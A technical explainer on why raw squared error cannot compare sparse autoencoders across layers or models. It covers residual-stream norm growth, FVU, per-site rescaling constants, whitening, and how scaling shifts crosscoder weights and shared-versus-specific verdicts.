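# Activation rescaling and the comparison of sparse autoencoder error across layers and models

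## Why raw squared error cannot be compared between layers or models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of the model's activations and reconstructs it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the SAE's dictionary. Researchers hope that individual directions will represent things a person can recognise, and some do. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) describes two such directions in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. One promotes the first names of presidents, and the other activates on short expressions of thanks or apology.

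The usual measure of how well an SAE rebuilds its input is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. This ranks two equally sparse SAEs well enough if they were trained at the same place in the same model. It is not a reliable way to judge whether layer 5 of a model is easier to decompose than layer 40, or whether one model is easier to decompose than another, because the vectors at those places have different sizes and larger vectors tend to give larger squared distances.

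### The residual stream and its normalisation

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as the token's entry in a learned table, its embedding, and every layer then adds something to it. A layer consists of two sublayers: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the step through one layer in two lines, with h for the stream as it enters the layer:

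h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Neither line overwrites h. A later layer can remove what an earlier layer added only by adding its negative.

Norm( ) is layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. Before the gain, the output always has length √d, where d is the model's width (the number of coordinates in the stream), so the sublayer receives the stream's direction but almost no information about its length. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that two streams with the same direction but different lengths produce about the same sublayer output, and that adding this output changes the short stream's direction a lot and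 the long one's very little.

The norm of an activation vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A site is one place in one model where researchers read activations, such as the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. SAEs usually train on the residual stream between sublayers, before any normalisation, so their inputs keep the full range of norms that normalisation removes before each sublayer.

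### What an SAE computes and how researchers score it

Write x for an activation. The encoder turns it into a long list of numbers f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

W and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned vectors. The columns of D are the dictionary. D has many more columns than the activation has coordinates, about 25,000 compared with 768 in Bloom's SAEs. Each column, together with the corresponding entry of f, is a latent. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero, so only a few latents are active on any one token.

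Training minimises the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² plus, in most designs, a penalty that keeps f sparse. Without some sparsity constraint, an SAE with more directions than coordinates could copy its input, and we would learn nothing from it. Early designs penalise the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 penalty). TopK SAEs keep the K largest entries and zero the rest. JumpReLU SAEs zero every entry below a threshold learned for that latent. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained more than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

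Three scores come out of this, each an average over many tokens:

raw squared error = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

L0 = average number of non-zero entries in f

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

In the last line, x̄ is the mean activation at the site, so the denominator is the error of always predicting the mean. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than predicting the mean. "Variance explained" is one minus FVU. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses the same formula, but is mostly about how a few tokens with extreme norms can distort it.

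Small differences in how explained variance is calculated can change the score. The 2026 paper *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* computes it from the variance of the error in each coordinate. This score would not penalize an SAE whose reconstructions were all off by the same fixed vector, whereas FVU would count the offset in full. Bloom's first code omitted the subtraction of the mean in the denominator, which makes the variance look too large and the SAE too good. When a reader pointed this out, Bloom restored the subtraction for the layers in question and got very similar figures, so the omission was harmless there, but it could matter at a site where the mean activation is large.

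Error also has to go with L0, because an SAE that may use more latents per token will nearly always reconstruct better.

### Why activations grow with depth

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, measured across dozens of prompts, most of which GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2's training text. The growth is close to exponential and is steadiest from layer 5 to layer 41. Activations also grow in other models, at different rates. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the typical size of a coordinate rises from about 2 to nearly 16, and the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. Lieberum and colleagues report that raw norms in Gemma 2 can vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites, a much wider range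 than in GPT-2 XL.

Some growth follows from addition alone. For a stream h and an update a,

‖h + a‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·a + ‖a‖²

so an update at right angles to the stream still lengthens it, as Figliolia and Millidge note, and only updates that keep pointing against the stream could hold it level. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer*, published in 2025, works through the simplest case. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared norm is L and the norm is about √L. The next layer then needs an output about √L long if it is to overwrite what is there.

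That is too slow for GPT-2 XL. Square-root growth from layer 5 to layer 41 would multiply the norm by about 2.9, and 1.045 compounded over the same 36 layers gives 4.9. The missing part comes from the later sublayers, whose outputs get longer with depth and point partly along the stream. Much of this is in the weights. The attention matrices of GPT-2 XL grow with depth at about the rate of the attention outputs, and MLPs that receive random vectors of constant size produce outputs that grow at the same rate between layers 30 and 43. (The random vectors give much larger outputs than real text does, so nobody should take the mechanism as fully understood.)

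The most plausible explanation for why training produces such weights is layer normalisation. To cancel a feature v that an early layer added, a late layer must add −v at the right size, which is hard because normalisation has removed the stream's overall scale from the layer's input. The layer can instead overshadow old features by adding new ones that are 4.5% larger, which doesn't require this precision. The next normalisation shrinks everything together, and the old features fade relative to the new.

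Most of the places where the norm does not grow smoothly still fit this account. At the first position in a prompt, which holds a fixed end-of-text marker, the norm rises sharply in the early layers, levels off and then falls. Attention at that position has no earlier tokens to draw on, so the vector is the same every time and a later layer can cancel it exactly. Padding tokens behave similarly. Some EleutherAI models in the GPT-Neo and Pythia families fit less well, because their norm drops in the later layers on ordinary text. Those models may have learned to predict the scale that normalisation removes, but this is a guess.

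In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that each layer's update tends to point against the stream through most of the first half of the network, which they interpret as erasing. The norm can still grow despite this cancelling. If an update is r times as long as the stream and has cosine c with it, the squared norm is multiplied by 1 + 2rc + r², which is above 1 whenever r exceeds −2c. For example, an update 0.3 times as long as the stream with a cosine of −0.1 cancels part of the stream but still makes it longer.

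Most training runs use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which Csordás and colleagues point out works against late layers with large outputs. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that networks could get around this penalty through the learned gains in layer normalisation, which many training recipes exempt from it. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found that these gains rise with depth in 16 pretrained models from 9 families, though they take this as a sign that the network encodes the layer's position, not as a workaround.

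### What growth does to the error

A norm that grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer increases about 8-fold over 48 layers, and the squared norm increases about 68-fold. (The first few layers of GPT-2 XL do not follow this steady rate, but its measured norms run from about 30 to a little over 200, so a factor of 8 is roughly right.) If the variance of the activations grows in proportion to the squared norm and is 900 at an early site, it is about 61,200 at the end of the network. Two SAEs, one at each site, that each leave 20% of the variance unexplained have the same FVU, 0.20, but their raw squared errors are 180 and about 12,240.

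Raw error can also reverse the ranking of two SAEs. A late SAE that missed only 1% of the variance would have a raw error of 612, more than three times that of the early SAE that missed 20%. A plot of raw error against depth would mostly show the growth of residual stream activations.

Bloom trained twelve SAEs on GPT-2 small, one on the residual stream entering each layer. Variance explained falls from 99.15% at the embeddings to 91.12% at layer 10, so FVU rises about tenfold, from 0.0085 to 0.0888. Raw squared error would multiply this rise by the growth in activation variance, and a reader with only the raw numbers could not separate the two. L0 also rises, from about 12 at the embeddings to 71 at layer 9, partly because Bloom used the same sparsity coefficient for every layer while the squared error grew faster than the sparsity penalty.

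FVU does not depend on activation scale, because multiplying x and x̂ by the same constant multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor. *FineScope* (2025) uses an FVU-style quantity as the training loss to keep errors comparable across layers. The problem also arises outside language models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) trains an SAE on an image classifier and uses explained variance as the main score for the same reason.

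Layers can still differ in error after activation size is divided out. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the scaling constants for layers 3 and 4 are 12.4 and 13.1, only 5% apart, yet FVU is about 0.113 at layer 3 and 0.155 at layer 4. FVU varies little across the eight training runs at each layer.

### Width, and two meanings of "mean squared error"

Models also differ in width d, and "mean squared error" can refer to two scores that differ by a factor of d. SAE papers usually sum the squared error over the vector's coordinates, giving ‖x − x̂‖², and average that sum over tokens, as *Feature Starvation* does. Much code also averages over the coordinates.

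Two groups of SAE developers who could not reconcile their errors found that both had averaged the squared error over coordinates, one over 768 and the other over 512. The usual definition sums over coordinates, so their reported errors were smaller by factors of 768 and 512, respectively.

Agreeing on whether to sum or average squared error over coordinates would help within a single model, but it does not settle comparisons between models. Suppose an SAE on GPT-2 small (width 768) and one on GPT-2 XL (width 1,600) each have a summed squared error of 2,000. The averages are 2.6 and 1.25, so the wider model looks about twice as good. If the error per coordinate is instead the same in both, the averages agree and the sums make the wider model look about twice as bad. Neither the sum nor the average accounts for the size of the original activations. FVU is the same under either convention,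 because the factor of d cancels as long as the numerator and denominator use the same one.

Researchers have four main ways to compare SAEs from different layers or models. They can divide all activations at a site by one constant so that their average size equals a set value. If several layers or models share one SAE, they can scale each layer's or model's activations before passing them to it. They can divide each token's activation by its own norm, much as the model's normalisation does before each sublayer. Or they can replace the original activation in the model with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

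## Dividing each site's activations by one constant

The simplest way to handle growth in activation size is to divide all the activations at a site by one constant, their typical size at that site. This is called fixed-scalar rescaling. It preserves each activation's direction and the relative lengths of different tokens' vectors, and multiplying by the constant reverses it. It also lets SAE developers reuse most of their training settings across sites. This was especially useful to Lieberum and colleagues, who trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with a single learning rate.

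### The recipe

The developer runs the model on a sample of text, records the norms of the activations at the site, and computes a constant C from them. Lieberum and colleagues choose C so that the rescaled activations have a mean squared norm of 1, which makes C the root mean square of the raw norms. Training then uses x/C in place of x. In the notation of the previous section, with the decoder's bias c also subtracted before encoding, as is common in training:

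f = σ(W(x/C − c) + b)

x̂ = C(Df + c)

After training, the developer folds C into the parameters, so that the SAE accepts raw activations and returns raw reconstructions:

b′ = C·b − C·Wc

c′ = C·c

θ′ = C·θ

Here θ holds the JumpReLU thresholds, and W and D are unchanged. Multiplying everything inside σ by C gives Wx + b′. Multiplying both a value and its JumpReLU threshold by C never changes whether the value passes, so the same latents are active on the same tokens, with activations C times as large. The decoder's output is therefore in the model's own units, and anyone who downloads the SAE can use it without knowing C.

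He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and folded their constants back in the same way. Their formula uses one factor for the whole site, although their text describes normalising each input to a norm of √d, which suggests a separate factor for each token. Some of the 256 are transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. These need one constant for the input and another for the output, and folding them in multiplies the decoder by their ratio. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) folds in both the mean and the standard deviation of the first buffer of activations.

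### Two targets, and when they disagree

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a different target, in which the constant makes the mean norm equal to √d, where d is the model's width, so that a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The work of He and colleagues uses this target too. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to an open-source training library, gives an example configuration that normalises by an expected average and sets the L1 coefficient to 5, which is also Anthropic's suggested default. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) keep the unit mean squared norm for their SAEs on the Gemma 3 models.

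If every activation at a site has the same norm, the two constants differ by a factor of exactly √d. This is the case for the transcoders of Lieberum and colleagues, which read the MLP's input just after RMSNorm. Every vector there has norm √d, so their constant is √d and Anthropic's would be 1.

When norms vary, the constants differ by more than a factor of √d, because the root mean square of unequal numbers is larger than their mean. If v is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean, the root mean square is √(1 + v²) times the mean. This factor is close to 1 for a moderate spread (1.04 when v = 0.3), but a few tokens with very large norms can make it large. Suppose 99 of every 100 tokens have norm 100 and the other has norm 3,000. The mean norm is then 129 and the root mean square is 316, so the ordinary tokens end up at 78% of the intended size under Anthropic's target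 and 32% under the Gemma Scope target.

Developers mostly avoid this by dropping the worst tokens. Lieberum et al. and He et al. both leave out the begin-of-text and end-of-text tokens. Lieberum et al. also leave out padding and, for their SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the fixed tokens that open the user's turn, because these have much larger norms than the rest. Two groups that drop different tokens will get different constants for the same site, so any report should give the rule for dropping tokens next to the constant.

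The choice of target also matters when comparing models of different widths. Anthropic says it wants one penalty coefficient λ to mean the same thing across transformers of different sizes. If norms are uniform, an L1 coefficient of 5 at Anthropic's target is equivalent to 5/√d at a norm of 1, which is 0.18 for a model of width 768 and 0.09 for one of width 3,072. At most one of the two targets can make λ mean the same thing in both models, and which one does, if either, probably depends on how many latents the wider model's activations need.

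### Why the scale changes the sparsity

Suppose we multiply every activation at a site by a, and scale an SAE's biases and latent activations to match. Its reconstruction is now a times as long, so its squared error grows by a². An L1 penalty grows by a, and an L0 penalty, being a count, does not grow at all. For the usual L1 loss this gives

a²‖x − x̂‖² + λa‖f‖₁ = a²(‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/a)‖f‖₁)

The factor a² in front doesn't change which SAE has the lowest loss, so training on activations a times as large is the same problem as training on the originals with the penalty λ/a, or λ/a² if the penalty is L0. The norm grows about eightfold through GPT-2 XL, so a single L1 coefficient would act about an eighth as strongly at the end of the network as at the start, and a single L0 coefficient about a sixty-fourth as strongly. The weaker penalty would let more latents stay active in the late-layer SAE,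 even if its activations are no harder to decompose.

| Training loss | Error term grows by | Sparsity term grows by | Strength of penalty relative to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error + L1 | a² | a | 1/a |
| Squared error + L0 | a² | 1 | 1/a² |
| Squared error ÷ variance + L1 | 1 | a | a |
| Unsquared error + L1 | a | a | 1 |

The L1 rows assume that training keeps the decoder's columns from growing. Otherwise the SAE could halve its activations and double its columns, which would cut the penalty without changing the output. Lieberum and colleagues hold the columns at length 1, while Anthropic's penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column.

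One developer trained SAEs on several layers of GPT-2 at once with a single L1 coefficient and found an L0 of around 100 in some layers and around 10 in others. L0 tended to rise with the layer's mean norm, although the linear fit was poor. The developer then multiplied the coefficient by the square of each layer's mean norm, using a modified SAE whose latents cannot exceed 1. The relationship between norm and L0 was no longer statistically significant, but L0 still rose and then fell across the layers. Because the developer changed both the latents and the coefficient, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the scaling.

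A developer can multiply the penalty coefficient λ by C for an L1 penalty, or by C² for an L0 penalty, instead of dividing the activations by C. The two methods are equivalent apart from their effects on the optimiser, but dividing the activations is more convenient because one division accounts for every setting that depends on their scale.

Two other proposals change the error term instead. The first divides the squared error by the variance of the activations. If the L1 penalty stays in raw units, this overcorrects, and sites with larger activations get sparser dictionaries, as the third row shows. The second trains on the unsquared error ‖x − x̂‖. Both loss terms then scale with a, so even without a constant, a given λ sets the same tradeoff between error and sparsity at any scale. But averaging unsquared errors gives less weight to tokens with large errors than averaging squared ones,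 so the SAE with the lowest loss is no longer the one with the lowest FVU at its sparsity. The learning rate may also need to change with the scale.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so none of this applies to them. He and colleagues rescale their TopK SAEs anyway, to keep their other hyperparameters consistent, and they use one learning rate for all 256. Sharing a learning rate is a good reason to rescale, because their optimiser, Adam, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. If activations are eight times as large at one site as at another, the decoder's bias has to move eight times as far to reach the mean activation, so a learning rate that suits the second site will be slow at the first.

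The bandwidth of a JumpReLU SAE also depends on the scale of the activations. It is the width of the window around a threshold within which activations contribute to that threshold's gradient. If the window is too narrow, the gradients are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE isn't sparse. If it is too wide, reconstruction suffers. Lieberum and colleagues settled on 0.001 after sweeps over several layers and sites, and they say that this value works when the mean squared norm is 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a bandwidth of 2, which is about 42 times as wide after adjusting for the different normalization targets. The unadjusted ratio is 2,000, and the targets differ in scale by a factor of 48 at a width of 2,304, that of Gemma 2 2B.

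Anthropic's 2025 recipe keeps the √d constant and replaces the L1 penalty with λ·tanh(4f) on each latent, assuming decoder columns of length 1. This penalty is nearly proportional to activations below about 0.1, while above about 0.5 it is nearly constant and so roughly counts active latents. If the activations grew tenfold, many latents would move from the first range into the second, and compensating would require changing the 4 as well as λ. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues train towards a chosen L0, such as 10 or 50, by penalising the squared distance from it. Scale matters here too, because at a site with larger activations the error term would outweigh the penalty and the SAE would settle further above its target.

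Rescaling does not make L0 equal across sites. Anthropic's 2024 update reports results for three sites in small transformers, all rescaled and all with 131,072 latents. With λ = 5, L0 is 39 for the MLP of a one-layer model, 70 for an MLP in a four-layer model and 33 for that model's residual stream. With λ = 2, the figures are 100, 264 and 82. L0 thus varies two- to threefold across these sites, much less than the tenfold spread on raw GPT-2 activations, though the models differ and the comparison is not controlled. Some of the remaining spread must come from the sites themselves, which may need different numbers of latents. Some may come from the instability of L0. Anthropic also describes cases in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

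### What the constant leaves alone, and what it fails to fix

Once an SAE is trained, folding C into or out of its weights changes only its raw error score. FVU does not depend on scale, and L0 stays the same because the same latents are active. Delta loss, the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, stays the same because the model receives the same vector. C is useful almost entirely because it affects which SAE training produces, through the penalty and the other settings above.

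It is tempting to go further and compare the rescaled errors themselves. If the mean squared norm is 1 at every site, an error of 0.08 means that the SAE missed 8% of the squared norm, and this has the same meaning everywhere. But it is a fraction of the wrong total. The mean squared norm splits into two parts:

average of ‖x‖² = ‖x̄‖² + average of ‖x − x̄‖²

The mean squared norm of a site's activations is the squared length of their mean plus their variance. An SAE can reconstruct the mean without any active latents, because its decoder bias can learn that vector. Rescaled error includes the squared length of the mean in its denominator, whereas FVU divides by the variance alone.

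Suppose two sites each have a mean squared norm of 1 after rescaling. At site A, the mean vector accounts for 0.6 of that and the SAE's error is 0.08. At site B, the mean vector accounts for 0.1 and the error is 0.12. Site A has the lower rescaled error, but its variance is only 0.4, so its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 0.20. Site B's is 0.12 ÷ 0.9 = 0.13. The SAE at site B does better on the part of the activations that varies from token to token, which is what the latents are meant to explain.

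He and colleagues define "explained variance" as one minus the squared error divided by ‖x‖², with no mean subtracted, so it is really one minus a rescaled error. Applied to each site as a whole, the formula would give 0.92 for A and 0.88 for B. Bloom similarly omitted the mean subtraction, which did no harm in GPT-2 small, but a reader can't assume the same for Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic's target, a mean norm of √d, adds a second distortion because the mean squared norm then exceeds d unless all the norms are equal. In the earlier example, where one token in 100 is thirty times as long as the others, the mean squared norm is 6d. An SAE that missed 10% of the squared norm at that site would have a squared error of 0.6 per coordinate, compared with 0.1 at a site with uniform norms.

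Both problems go away if the developer subtracts the mean activation and then divides by the root mean square of what is left. The rescaled error then exactly equals FVU. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean before training, as does Sharma, though Sharma does not rescale afterwards. Anyone who only wants to compare finished SAEs can skip the rescaling and compute FVU.

### Scaling each coordinate or direction separately

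Dividing by a single constant scales every direction equally. Some researchers go further and equalise the variance of different directions. Z-scoring subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Whitening rotates the activations onto their principal axes, the uncorrelated directions along which they vary, and then scales each axis to a variance of 1.

If the training error is computed on the transformed activations, these methods change how much each part of the activation contributes to it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1. One SAE reconstructs the first perfectly and explains none of the variance in the second. Its FVU is 0.01, but after z-scoring, both coordinates carry equal weight and it rises to 0.50. A second SAE leaves 2% of the first coordinate's variance unexplained and reconstructs the other perfectly. Its FVU is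 0.02 before z-scoring and 0.01 after, so z-scoring reverses the ranking of the two SAEs, which dividing by a single constant could not do. An FVU from z-scored activations therefore can't be compared with one from raw activations, even for the same site.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, z-score each coordinate before training TopK SAEs on five small language models. They return to the native scale for their main experiment, which swaps latent values between languages inside the running model. Their results for the Qwen models stayed stable in a check in z-scored space on selected layers.

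The best evidence on whitening comes from Sarawatula and Klindt's *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025). They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with and without whitening on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They applied the encoder and sparsity penalty to whitened activations but, unlike in plain whitening, converted the reconstruction back to the original activation space before computing the error. Training therefore measures error as it does for an ordinary SAE, and the explained-variance figures with and without whitening can be compared.

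Whitening made the SAEs worse at reconstruction. Explained variance fell from 0.813 to 0.772 for the ReLU SAEs and from 0.837 to 0.794 for the TopK SAEs. Accuracy on sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can answer a yes-or-no question about the text using a single latent, rose from about 0.76 to 0.81 for both kinds of SAE. The ReLU SAEs also improved on two tests of whether removing a few latents removes one concept and spares others, while the TopK SAEs showed no significant change on either.

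Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that ReLU SAEs benefit more from whitening than TopK SAEs because they can spread a concept over latents of varying strength, while TopK discards the weak ones. Another possible explanation is a difference in sparsity. The ReLU comparison kept λ fixed, and whitening changes the scale of the activations on which the penalty acts, so the whitened and ordinary SAEs may well have had different L0. The TopK comparison is cleaner because it held L0 at 80 or 160, and whitening still improved probing there.

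The loss of fidelity is expected, because whitening gives every direction equal influence on which latents become active, including directions that may hold mostly noise. Sarawatula and Klindt think the SAE uses some of its capacity on those directions. The loss can be much larger at sites where a single direction holds nearly all the variance. When Delisle and Tan whitened activations from Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside that direction fell by 39%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE.

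## Scaling the layers or models that share one dictionary

When each site has its own SAE, the scaling constant affects how that SAE trains but creates no trade-off between sites. A trade-off appears when one dictionary reconstructs several layers of a model, or the activations of two models. Training then minimises the sum of the errors across layers or models, and a latent that helps with one takes up dictionary space that another could have used. The scale of each layer's or model's activations determines how much its errors count in that sum.

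### A layer's scale is its weight

Suppose the developer divides the activations at layer l by a constant sₗ. The squared error at that layer shrinks by sₗ². In the model's own units it equals the layer's variance Vₗ times its FVU, so

shared error = Σ wₗ · FVUₗ, where wₗ = Vₗ ÷ sₗ²

Without any scaling, each layer's weight is its variance. In GPT-2 XL, where the norm grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, the squared norm grows by about 1.092. If this rate held throughout, the share of the total squared norm in the last 10 of the 48 layers would be

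(1.092⁴⁸ − 1.092³⁸) ÷ (1.092⁴⁸ − 1) ≈ 0.59

The first 10 layers hold only about 2% of the total, whereas equal weights would give them 10/48, or 21%. If variance is proportional to squared norm, lowering the last layer's FVU by 0.01 reduces the raw sum as much as lowering the first layer's by 0.63. A dictionary trained on the raw sum could nearly ignore the early layers and still score well.

Dividing each layer by its root mean square norm, as in Gemma Scope, removes most but not all of this imbalance. Each layer's FVU is then weighted by the fraction of the layer's squared norm that varies from token to token. That fraction was 0.4 for site A and 0.9 for site B in the previous section, so in a shared dictionary a given FVU would count more than twice as much at B as at A. Subtracting each layer's mean before computing its scaling constant makes the weights equal.

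### How each design sets the weights

The simplest shared dictionary is an ordinary SAE trained on every layer at once. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) treat each layer's vector for each token as a separate training example and pass them all through the same encoder and decoder. They standardise the vectors to zero mean and unit variance before the encoder and undo this after the decoder. They divide the squared error by the variance of the input to keep the layers with the largest activations from dominating the loss. Every batch also holds the same number of vectors from each layer, so no layer gets more weight from having more examples.

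One term in Lawson and colleagues' loss still depends on raw scale. Like many SAE developers, they add an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, those not active for 10 million tokens. This loss trains the dead latents to predict the error the live ones leave. It is the plain squared error, multiplied by 1/32. In the SAEs for Pythia-70m, a higher share of dead latents went with a lower auxiliary loss and a higher FVU at the last layer. Lawson and colleagues attribute this to the larger scale of that layer's activations.

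Their multi-layer SAEs have about the same FVU at each layer as an SAE trained on that layer alone, in the three Pythia models where they compared the two. They left out the last layer because its activations represent only the model's next-token predictions. With 32 active latents, FVU averaged over layers is between 0.08 and 0.11 for five Pythia models and GPT-2 small, 0.21 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 for Llama 3.2 3B.

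A crosscoder keeps a separate encoder and decoder for each layer but computes one list of latent activations for all of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it as

f = ReLU(Σ Wₗxₗ + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

loss = Σ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ at layer 1 + ‖dᵢ‖ at layer 2 + …)

where dᵢ at layer l is latent i's column in Dₗ. A layer with large activations affects this in two places. It dominates the encoder's sum at first, which training can correct by shrinking Wₗ. It also dominates the error term, which training cannot correct, because that term defines the goal. Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalise each layer separately before training, so that each one "contributes comparably to the loss".

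With the same total number of latents, a crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model reached a clearly lower loss than 18 separate SAEs. At large budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice the computation to match the SAEs. Both results use a loss summed over normalised layers, which treats all layers as equally important.

McDougall and colleagues scale each layer's activations to a mean squared norm of 1 in their multi-layer dictionaries for Gemma 3, as they do in their single-layer ones. Their crosscoders read four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. They say that scaling each layer separately makes training more stable, especially because they initialize the weights from trained single-layer SAEs. This makes sense, since those SAEs learned their thresholds on activations scaled the same way.

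The same release includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains its cross-layer transcoders on the unweighted sum of squared errors over layers, so layers with larger MLP outputs count more in the loss. Scale also affects the sparsity penalty, λ·tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·aᵢ), where aᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ concatenates all its decoder vectors. A layer with large outputs increases ‖dᵢ‖, which can push the latent into the flat part of the tanh curve.

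When a crosscoder spans two models, the models may differ in width as well as norm. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. It scales each model's activations to a median norm of √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are the two widths. In the second pair, GPT-OSS-20B has width 2,880 and the DeepSeek model has width 4,096, so both get a median norm of about 59. If each model were scaled to its own √d instead, the DeepSeek model's squared norm would be 1.42 times as large as GPT-OSS-20B's, and its errors would probably weigh more only because it is wider.

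Jiralerspong and Bricken also exclude from the loss any vector more than twice as long as the median in its batch. In Qwen, some vectors, mostly at the first token, are up to ten times the median length. A vector ten times the median length has a hundred times the squared norm of a median-length one, so a few of them could outweigh the rest of the batch in the loss, even though they barely change the median used for scaling.

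In *ReSAE*, scaling goes back to being bookkeeping. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose a few layers and fit a linear map (plus a constant) from each one to the next. They then train an SAE only on the part of each later layer that the map fails to predict. If r is that remainder, they divide it by

σ = √(average of ‖r‖² ÷ d)

with a tiny constant added for safety. Each layer has its own encoder, decoder and number of active latents, and no layer's error changes another layer's SAE. Multiplying one layer's loss by ten would therefore not take any latents away from the others. The earliest chosen layer has nothing before it to predict it, so there Poduval and colleagues subtract the mean instead. Since the fitted map includes a constant, the remainder also averages about zero, and the scaled error is very nearly the FVU of the remainder.

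### How scale can change a verdict of "shared" or "specific"

Researchers use crosscoders to find out which latents belong to one model or layer and which to both. The usual test is the relative decoder norm,

R = ‖d in A‖ ÷ (‖d in A‖ + ‖d in B‖)

R is near 1 for a latent specific to A, near 0 for one specific to B, and near 0.5 for a shared one. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the same ratio to compare base and fine-tuned models.

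Both norms in R are in the units of the rescaled activations. Converting them back to the models' own units multiplies each by its constant. Suppose B's constant is four times A's, and call a latent shared if R is between 0.3 and 0.7. (Lindsey and colleagues use this range, which they call arbitrary, when they compare an MLP's input with its output.)

| Decoder norm in A | Decoder norm in B | R, rescaled units | R, models' own units |
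|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 (shared) | 0.20 (specific to B) |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 (specific to A) | 0.50 (shared) |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 (specific to A) | 1.00 (specific to A) |

The change affects every latent except one with a norm of exactly zero. A scale difference of a factor of 7/3 is enough to move a latent with R = 0.5 out of the range, and GPT-2 XL's norm grows by that factor in 20 layers. A base model and its fine-tuned version usually have similar norms, so the problem should be much smaller for them than for distant layers or unrelated models.

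Rescaling a model's activations before training can change whether a latent looks shared or specific to one model, because the L1 penalty shortens decoders. Suppose a latent is always active at the same strength and overlaps with no other. Let m be the length of its true contribution to one model's activations, and u the length that the crosscoder learns. Minimising (m − u)² + λu gives u = m − λ/2, or zero if m is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a latent that contributes 1.0 to A and 0.3 to B has learned lengths of 0.8 and 0.1, so R = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89 and it looks specific to A. If the developer doubles B's activations, B's learned length becomes 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and R falls to 0.67, which counts as shared. If the developer halves them, B's learned length is zero and R is 1.

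*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), which compares Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, calls this loss of a real contribution Complete Shrinkage. The paper argues that a base decoder norm of zero does not prove that a latent is specific to the chat model. Other latents may also carry the same content in the base model, a case the paper calls Latent Decoupling.

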